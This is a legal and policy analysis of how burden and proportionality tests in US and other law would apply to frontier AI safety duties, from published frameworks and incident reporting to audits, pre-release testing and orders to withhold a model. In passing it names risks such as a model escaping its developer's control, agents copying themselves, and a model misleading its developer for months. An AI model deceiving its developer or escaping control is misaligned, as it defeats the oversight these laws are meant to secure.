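Law firms describe the three frontier laws differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write of an emerging "patchwork" of state AI laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework". The second description seems more accurate for now, because the laws use almost identical definitions, and where they differ, a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident to each state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

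The Illinois mudguard law was different because no trailer could comply with both it and Arkansas's law. An equivalent conflict in AI would arise only if one state required what another forbade. For example, one state might require developers to correct a model whose decisions disadvantage a racial group, while another banned any adjustment for race. A company could perhaps run different versions in the two states, but the burden would be much greater than filing two reports.

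State duties that do not conflict can still be burdensome in combination. If every state copied the Illinois audit requirement, a developer would pay for one audit if all fifty accepted it, but for fifty if each insisted on its own auditor. The second outcome is the kind of burden that led the Supreme Court to strike down Arizona's cantaloupe law. Illinois's law is safer because it does not require an auditor from Illinois. The filing fees in New York and Illinois would also add up, but each covers only a share of what that state spends on running its law.

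All three legislatures also prepared for the objection that a lighter measure would have worked as well. If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, officials can designate it, and a developer that follows it also complies with the state's reporting duty. California's and New York's laws permit but do not require officials to designate such a standard, so a developer could complain if they refused without a good reason.

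### Benefits for Californians

Bullock expects most judges to defer to the legislature on the laws' benefits. a16z says the state laws are unlikely to improve safety much, but Bullock answers that this is a policy judgement and that New York's legislators disagree. California has better evidence than Iowa had for its truck ban. California's legislature relied on hearing testimony and an expert report requested by the governor, and it found that some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. Under the milk-jug decision, this evidence is probably enough to show that legislators could reasonably have expected a benefit.

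The finding that major developers already publish frameworks makes the burden of California's law look small, but it also suggests that the law adds little. The state's best reply is that the law makes voluntary promises enforceable and requires similar ones from companies that would rather not make any. Developers can also change a voluntary policy without explaining why.

a16z has a more interesting argument, which is that the costs outside the state far outweigh the benefits inside it. *Pike* refers to "local" benefits, and about one American in nine lives in California. Suppose ten developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance, and the law reduced the expected harm from AI catastrophes across the country by $90 million a year (both figures are invented). The country would gain $4.50 for each dollar spent. But Californians' share of the benefit would be only about $10 million,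 half the cost. A law that was plainly worth having could fail a strict comparison of total costs with local benefits.

A judge is unlikely to calculate it that way. Under *Pike*, the relevant burden is the one on interstate commerce, and much of the $20 million would be ordinary compliance spending by companies based in California. Nobody can confidently estimate the reduction in harm either, and the state wins close cases.

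### Conduct outside the state

Challengers could instead argue that the state is regulating conduct beyond its borders, which a court could decide without weighing the law's burdens against its benefits. In a legal memo on state AI laws, the American Innovators Network (2025), an advocacy group for start-ups, cites the Eighth Circuit's ruling against Minnesota's drug-pricing law as evidence that this argument survived National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. Because that ruling concerned prices and none of the frontier AI laws sets a price, a developer would have to persuade a court to extend it to safety rules.

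A developer could argue that SB 53 regulates conduct wholly outside California. The Harvard essay says that existing state AI laws do not purport to do this, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit. Read literally, it would cover a company that trained a model in Texas, used it only there and never offered it to a Californian. If the company's revenue was high enough, it would also have to send California summaries of any assessment of the risks from that internal use.

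New York limited its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this limit may help against legal challenges. It probably will, although nearly every commercial model operates partly in New York. For those models, the act also covers the developer's internal use outside the state.

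The gap in SB 53 is unlikely to invalidate the whole law. A court could read the law as applying only to companies with some connection to California, or block its use against the Texan company and leave the rest in force. Under SB 53, if one application is invalid, the others remain valid. The leading developers all have users in California, so they would gain little from either result.

### Duties that change the model itself

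Commerce clause claims become more serious when a state requires a developer to change its model rather than produce a document. A developer trains one large model for the whole country and could not afford to train another for each state. If California ordered a developer to leave certain biology papers out of the training data, people in Ohio would also get a model that was less capable in biology.

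Many rules about a model's behaviour do not require this, because a developer can put filters or extra instructions around the same model for users in one state. Whether a duty can be confined in this way matters more than whether it sounds like regulation of "development" or "use":

| Duty | Can the developer confine it to one state? | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or report incidents | It does not need to | Minnesota's milk jugs, upheld |
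| Block certain outputs | Usually, if the model runs on its own servers | California's pork rule, upheld |
| Test a model before releasing it in the state | Yes, by releasing it later there | California's pork rule, upheld |
| Train the model differently | No | Illinois's mudguards, struck down |
| Change a model that nobody uses in the state | No | Minnesota's drug prices, blocked |

A training rule could still survive, because the pork producers also faced changes to what they did in other states, and they lost. The rule would be most likely to fail if it contradicted another state's rule and the state had little evidence of a benefit, as in the mudguard case. If no other state had a rule on the subject, the developer could follow this one everywhere, and would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed the benefit to the state's residents.

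The ten-week test is easier to defend than a training rule because the developer may not have to change the model. If California required the test before release to Californians, a developer could launch elsewhere first and release the model in California later. It might instead delay the launch everywhere because it found a ten-week lag in so large a market unacceptable, but Justice Gorsuch would probably not count that choice as a burden. The developer would answer, as Justice Kavanaugh did in the pork case, that California's market is too large to give up.

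The wording of the duty would then matter a lot. A rule that "no developer may offer a model to people in this state until it has completed these tests" regulates a transaction inside the state. A rule that required the tests before a developer used a model internally would apply to a laboratory in Texas, and would invite the argument that defeated Minnesota. But some of the worst risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, can arise before release. A state could safely cover those risks at laboratories within its borders, and several of the leading ones are in California.

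## What decided the outcomes, and how safety duties on AI developers would fare

No court seems to have applied a burden test to an AI safety duty yet, so any forecast has to start from the older cases. Here they are, sorted by the five questions that every burden test raises:

| Test | Whose burden? | Compared with what? | How large? | Who proves it? | Who decides? | Fate of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
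| *Pike* balancing | Interstate trade | Local benefits | Clearly excessive | Challenger | Judges, mostly trusting the legislature | Usually survived |
| Disabled workers (US) | The employer | Its resources | Significant | Employer | Judge or jury | Survived on cost, but workers lost on other grounds |
| Accessible banknotes | The Treasury | Its resources | Undue | Treasury | Judges | Survived, decades late |
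| Religious workers, 1977–2023 | The employer | Nothing | More than trifling | Employer | Mostly judges | Defeated |
| Religious workers since 2023 | The employer | Its whole business | Substantial | Employer | Judge or jury | Stronger, except in vaccine cases |
| Asbestos ban | Industry, product by product | Lives saved and milder measures | More than the lightest adequate measure | EPA | Judges, looking closely | Defeated |
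| Benzene limit | Not reached | Not reached | Risk had to be significant first | OSHA | Judges, reviewing OSHA | Delayed nine years |
| Cotton dust limit | The industry | Nothing | Unachievable | OSHA, then each mill | OSHA, with court review | Survived |
| Cooling water rule | Power plants | Benefits | Left to EPA | EPA had to justify its choice | EPA, with deference | Weakened |
| Mercury limits | Power plants | All relevant factors | Left to EPA | EPA had to consider cost | EPA, with court review | Survived in practice |
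| EU hormone ban | Traders | The ban's aims | Manifestly inappropriate | Challenger | Legislators, with light review | Survived |
| Disabled workers (EU) | The employer | Its resources | Disproportionate | Employer | National judges | Survived in the Danish hospital case |
| British workplace safety | The employer, ignoring its finances | The risk removed | Grossly disproportionate | Employer | Inspectors and courts | Survived |

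Only two of these tests clearly defeated the duty, the pre-2023 test for religious workers and the test for asbestos, so any pattern is tentative.

Who had the burden of proof doesn't explain both results. Employers had to prove hardship in the religious accommodation cases, and workers still lost. OSHA also had to justify its cotton dust limit, and it won.

A low threshold for defeating a duty explains the outcomes better. An employer had to show only a cost that was more than trifling, and a company fighting the asbestos ban had to show only that a milder measure might have been adequate. But the EU hormone ban survived a very similar "least onerous" requirement because the judges hardly questioned the legislators' choice. A low threshold seems to defeat a duty when judges also look closely at the evidence.

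The asbestos ban failed partly because the court demanded quantified benefits, and that demand is probably the biggest threat these tests pose to AI rules. It is less of a problem in Britain, where a lack of figures counts against the employer.

### Why win rates mislead

How often each side won is a poor measure of a duty's strength. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Trials are expensive, so two sides that expect the same result usually settle. Cases go to trial mainly when the sides disagree about who will win, which happens most often when a case is close to the legal threshold.

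Suppose 100 workers ask for accommodations, the cheapest costing $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. Everyone can predict the outcome unless the cost is within about $5,000 of the threshold, so only those requests go to trial:

| | Employer excused above $90,000 | Employer excused above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without a trial | 85 | 5 |
| Worker wins at trial | 5 | 5 |
| Employer wins at trial | 5 | 5 |
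| Refused without a trial | 5 | 85 |

Employers win half the trials under either rule, but 90 workers get what they need under the $90,000 threshold and only 10 do under the $10,000 one.

Priest and Klein expected win rates to move away from 50 percent when one side has more to lose. An employer that faces many similar claims worries about precedent more than a single worker does, so it tends to settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it is likely to win. This may partly explain why employers won 93 percent of reported cases in the early years of US disability law.

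The theory fits challenges to regulations less well, because trade associations sue over many major rules even when their chances are poor. With regulations, the selection happens earlier, when an agency decides which rules to write. After 1991 EPA issued no more bans like the one on asbestos, so it could not lose another case of that kind, and its court record would have looked better as a result.

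Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, so there will be too few AI judgments to count anyway.

### What the duties would cost

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, an outside audit costing $20 million (a hypothetical figure) would take 0.04 percent of that revenue. A duty that cut off all revenue for six weeks would cost about $5.8 billion, or nearly 12 percent. A phrase like "unduly burdensome" would have to cover both duties, even though the second is almost 290 times as expensive.

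The $5.8 billion is roughly the most a delayed release would cost, and the loss would likely be smaller because the developer would keep selling its older models. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $580 million in lost sales, and more if customers switched permanently to a rival. An order to withdraw the company's main model would cost it much closer to $5.8 billion.

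It is harder to predict how courts would treat small developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would require a yearly compliance audit from any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company just above both thresholds might earn $17 million a year and spend $333 million a year on AI. A $20 million audit would cost more than its annual revenue but only 6 percent of its annual AI spending. A judge would probably excuse this company based on its revenue, but probably wouldn't after considering the money it had raised from investors.

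### What averting a catastrophe is worth

The benefit of a safety duty is far more uncertain than its cost. Suppose a duty made a catastrophe with a million deaths slightly less likely. Valuing each life at $10 million, we can compare the benefit with the cost of the audit and of six weeks without revenue:

| Cut in probability | Expected lives saved | Value | Worth a $20 million audit? | Worth a $5.8 billion shutdown? |
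|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | No | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $1 million | No | No |

The audit breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 500,000, and the shutdown breaks even at about 1 in 1,700. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which row is right. An expert witness could reasonably defend any of them, and the value changes a thousandfold between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

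This makes the burden of proof unusually important. A regulator that has to prove the cut is at least 1 in 500,000 will probably fail, and so will a developer that has to prove it is smaller. In an ordinary pollution case, the evidence usually narrows the range enough for the judge to decide on the merits.

The British standard would change some of the answers. With a factor of 10, a developer would have to accept costs of up to $10 billion for a benefit of $1 billion, so it would have to carry out even the six-week shutdown if that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000.

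### Three designs for a qualifier

Suppose a legislature put a qualifier inside an AI safety statute. It could copy one of three older designs:

- **Clearly excessive:** the developer must prove that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit, much as a challenger must under *Pike*.
- **Hardship:** the developer must prove that the cost is substantial relative to its own resources, as US employers must.
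- **Least burdensome:** the regulator must prove that no lighter measure would be adequate, as EPA had to do for asbestos.

The table gives rough chances that a court would uphold each duty against the developer with $50 billion in revenue. These chances are judgments based on the older cases and don't account for free speech or preemption claims.

| Duty | Clearly excessive | Hardship | Least burdensome |
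|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | over 95% | over 95% | 80% |
| Report incidents | over 95% | over 95% | 80% |
| Outside audits | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Testing and mitigation before release | 85% | 75% | 25% |
| Delay or withhold release | 65% | 35% | 15% |

The figures for the "least burdensome" test assume that the regulator tries to impose the duty. After the asbestos ruling, EPA mostly didn't try, so the prospects under that test are worse than the table suggests.

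#### Publishing a safety framework

A framework costs a large developer so little that neither a hardship defence nor a claim of clearly excessive burden would be worth the legal fees.

Under a least-burdensome requirement, a developer could offer to send its framework to the regulator in confidence instead of publishing it. The regulator would then have to show that publication adds something, for example that outside researchers can spot weaknesses officials miss. The regulator would probably succeed, particularly if the law let developers redact trade secrets and security details, as the FRONTIER Act would.

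Vague frameworks are a bigger threat to the duty to publish a safety framework than any burden test, because the duty could survive every legal challenge and still achieve little. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

#### Reporting incidents

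Reporting also costs developers little, but they could challenge the deadline under a test that requires the least burdensome design. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, as California does. Their July bill cut this to 72 hours. A developer could cite the sponsors' own earlier draft as proof that a lighter rule would be enough, and the regulator would need evidence that getting reports 12 days sooner matters.

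For AI agents that can copy themselves or break into other computers, that evidence should not be hard to find. It would be harder to find for a slow-moving problem, such as a model that had subtly misled its developer for months. A regulator could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline for a brief first notice and a longer one for the full analysis.

#### Outside audits

The hardship design protects audits best because a company can hardly call 0.04 percent of its revenue a substantial cost. The company could also cite staff time and the risk of giving outsiders access to its model weights, the files that contain the trained model. But the FRONTIER Act would let developers insist on measures such as on-site review and limits on copying, which would weaken the security argument.

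The regulator would struggle to show that an audit is the least burdensome measure. A developer would propose a lighter alternative, an internal review by staff who report directly to the board. Hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer under a legal mandate, so the regulator could not point to results. The developer could even quote supporters of regulation such as Bullock, who expects auditors under the Illinois law, whom the developers choose and pay, to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble. That prediction supports stricter rules about auditors, but in court it would also be evidence that audits as Illinois requires them bring little benefit.

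Audits that check whether a developer complies with its own framework are also easier to defend than audits that judge whether its safety practices are adequate, because they are cheaper and their conclusions are less open to dispute. But they do less for safety if the framework is weak. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would have auditors check large developers' compliance with their own frameworks, and only the very largest developers would need a licensed body to judge whether their safety practices are adequate.

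#### Testing and mitigation before release

Testing costs a large developer very little. The $15 million test in the running example is 0.03 percent of $50 billion in annual revenue. Requiring the test before release could cost far more, because it would delay the release by ten weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay would cost up to $960 million in lost sales.

A developer can reduce the delay before release by testing during training. A judge would ask why it hadn't, which considerably weakens a hardship defence. The cost of mitigation is harder to estimate because a safeguard that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some harmless ones, and the developer can argue that the customers it loses as a result are part of the burden.

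Under a "clearly excessive" test, the regulator would have a good chance of winning even without firm numbers, because doubt about the benefit counts in its favour. Under a "least burdensome" requirement, the same uncertainty would usually defeat the rule. The regulator would have to compare alternatives separately for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and repeat this for the next model a few months later, whereas EPA needed ten years for asbestos alone.

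A government could take over some of this work. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. If officials ran the tests, developers could not plausibly object to the cost of testing. But the wait would depend on how quickly officials worked, and a long delay would be developers' best argument for hardship.

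#### Delaying or withholding release

This is the only duty of the five for which a hardship defence would probably succeed. A judge who compared billions of dollars in lost revenue with the developer's resources could well call the cost substantial, and the hardship design gives the judge no clear reason to consider how dangerous the model is. A clearly excessive test is better here because the judge would also weigh the danger. Few judges would find a six-week delay clearly excessive if testers had watched the model help a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, but the developer would have a fair chance of winning if officials had only a general worry about powerful models.

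The hardship defence also depends on what the industry says in public. In September 2026 the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. A developer whose chief executive had asked for a slowdown would find it awkward to testify under oath that a six-week delay was an intolerable burden, though it could answer that a delay hurts much more when rivals do not have to wait.

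A requirement to use the least burdensome measure would nearly always defeat an order to withhold a model. A milder option is always available, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers or adding another filter, and the regulator would have to rule out each one while the model went unreleased.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power delays most court review. After the Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. During that time, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could wait more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. If the Secretary then made the order final, a court could suspend it only if it was arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion.

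Delay would help the government here, although it usually helps the company challenging a safety rule. The fine for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, which is only about 7 percent of daily revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year. The fine alone might not deter such a developer from disobeying, but the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations probably would.

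### "Reasonable" in the Senate draft

The most important qualifier now under discussion in Congress is "reasonable". On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were working on a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

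Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published the bill's text.

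In US negligence law, "reasonable care" is already a proportionality test. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A developer that skipped a $20 million audit would be careless if the audit cut the probability of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, but blameless if it cut it by 1 in 10 million. Requiring "reasonable" care therefore does not resolve the thousandfold uncertainty about how much an audit reduces the risk.

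Judge Learned Hand's approach to negligence has one advantage over the British reliance on good practice. Hand held that a whole industry can be careless, so a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skipped the same test.

The Senate draft would also improve on ordinary negligence law by acting before harm occurs. A victim normally has to wait for the harm and then prove that the defendant was careless, which is of little use against a catastrophe. Under the draft, the Secretary could ask for evidence in advance, and the developer, which knows most about its own model, would have to supply it. But the reports do not make clear who would have to convince the judge if a developer challenged a blocked release. If the government did, the draft could work almost like the least burdensome design in a close case, because the developer would argue that its existing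 safeguards were reasonable and officials would struggle to prove otherwise.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as a model that helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon. If federal judges read "reasonable" as requiring little, no stricter state law would apply to those risks.

An earlier draft by Marsha Blackburn, the senator who abandoned the 2025 moratorium deal, also uses a duty of care. Engadget's *Senator Blackburn introduces the first draft of a federal AI bill* quotes its aim as preventing and mitigating "foreseeable harm to users". That wording suits a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it suits biological weapons badly because most of the victims would never have used the model.

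None of this is close to becoming law. President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough. By the end of that month the Senate talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In October, Maria Cantwell published her own framework, which includes a testing role for the federal government (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

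### Small words in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has no general hardship defence, but it contains narrower qualifiers that could have a similar effect. Auditors would report whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. Developers would have to give auditors the information "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act would excuse a false statement in a report on a new model if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

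Developers would probably fight over these words first, especially "reasonably necessary", as employers did over "reasonable" accommodation. A developer could argue for months about whether an auditor needed to see the results of a failed test, and the auditor could not report on the test without them. The bill requires an outside body assessing one of the largest developers to describe any material limit on its access, which would at least make such a dispute visible.

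The bill also has a gap unrelated to its qualifiers. The largest developers would have to answer their assessors' recommendations within 14 days and could be fined for failing to answer, though the bill doesn't list refusing to make the recommended changes as a violation. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but short of that, a developer could simply disagree. Bullock criticised the June draft for much the same weakness.

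### Whether to include a qualifier at all

The best reason to include such a test is that regulators make mistakes, and some would be very expensive. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock writes that whether this was wise depended on how serious the underlying vulnerability was, and people disagreed about that. He also calls the legal powers potentially questionable and says the company got no due process. A developer in that position should have some way to argue that officials have overreacted.

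The science of safety testing is also immature, so a fixed list of tests will go out of date. A qualifier would let a developer skip a test researchers had shown to be useless, though a regulator empowered to update the list could remove that test for every developer at once.

Protecting small firms is the most popular reason and, for frontier models, the weakest, because a size threshold protects them without a trial. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". But thresholds go out of date, and the bill handles this badly. Officials could raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a company could build an equally dangerous model while falling below every threshold, and only Congress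 could change the law to cover it.

Another, less obvious argument for a qualifier is that leaving it out does not guarantee an absolute duty. The Supreme Court, for example, read a burden exception into the 1973 disability law. If legislators say nothing about burden, the first judge to hear a case may choose whatever test they think sensible.

The main arguments against a qualifier are that the developer knows its own costs better than the regulator does and that lawsuits take time. Even a weak defence can lead to a settlement, because a regulator with 40 staff may prefer a few tests now to all of them after a two-year lawsuit.

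These arguments have different force for different duties. Frameworks and incident reports cost so little that a qualifier would mainly create lawsuits, so legislators should leave it out and state plainly that cost is no defence. Audits need a size threshold and little else. Testing and orders to withhold a model can cost enough, and go wrong badly enough, to justify a qualifier, provided that the legislature writes it narrowly. For example:

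> A developer must complete each required test before release unless it proves that the cost of the test is grossly disproportionate to the risk the test addresses. That cost does not include delay the developer could have avoided by starting earlier.

"Proves" places the burden of proof on the developer, so missing numbers count against the developer. "Grossly disproportionate" rules out the reading that hurt religious workers, under which anything more than a trifling cost was an undue burden. It also requires courts to weigh the burden against the size of the danger, which a pure hardship test would not. The second sentence copies the rule for American public bodies, which must still do whatever they can manage. The third covers delay, which is the largest burden of testing and the easiest to exaggerate. The chance that a court would uphold a ten-week test against a leading developer is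 perhaps 90 percent under this clause, compared with 25 percent under a least burdensome requirement.

The legislature would also need to decide whether a requirement stays in force while a court hears a challenge to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend an emergency order. A testing law could go further and let a judge suspend a required test only after finding that the developer will probably win and that releasing the untested model would not endanger the public.
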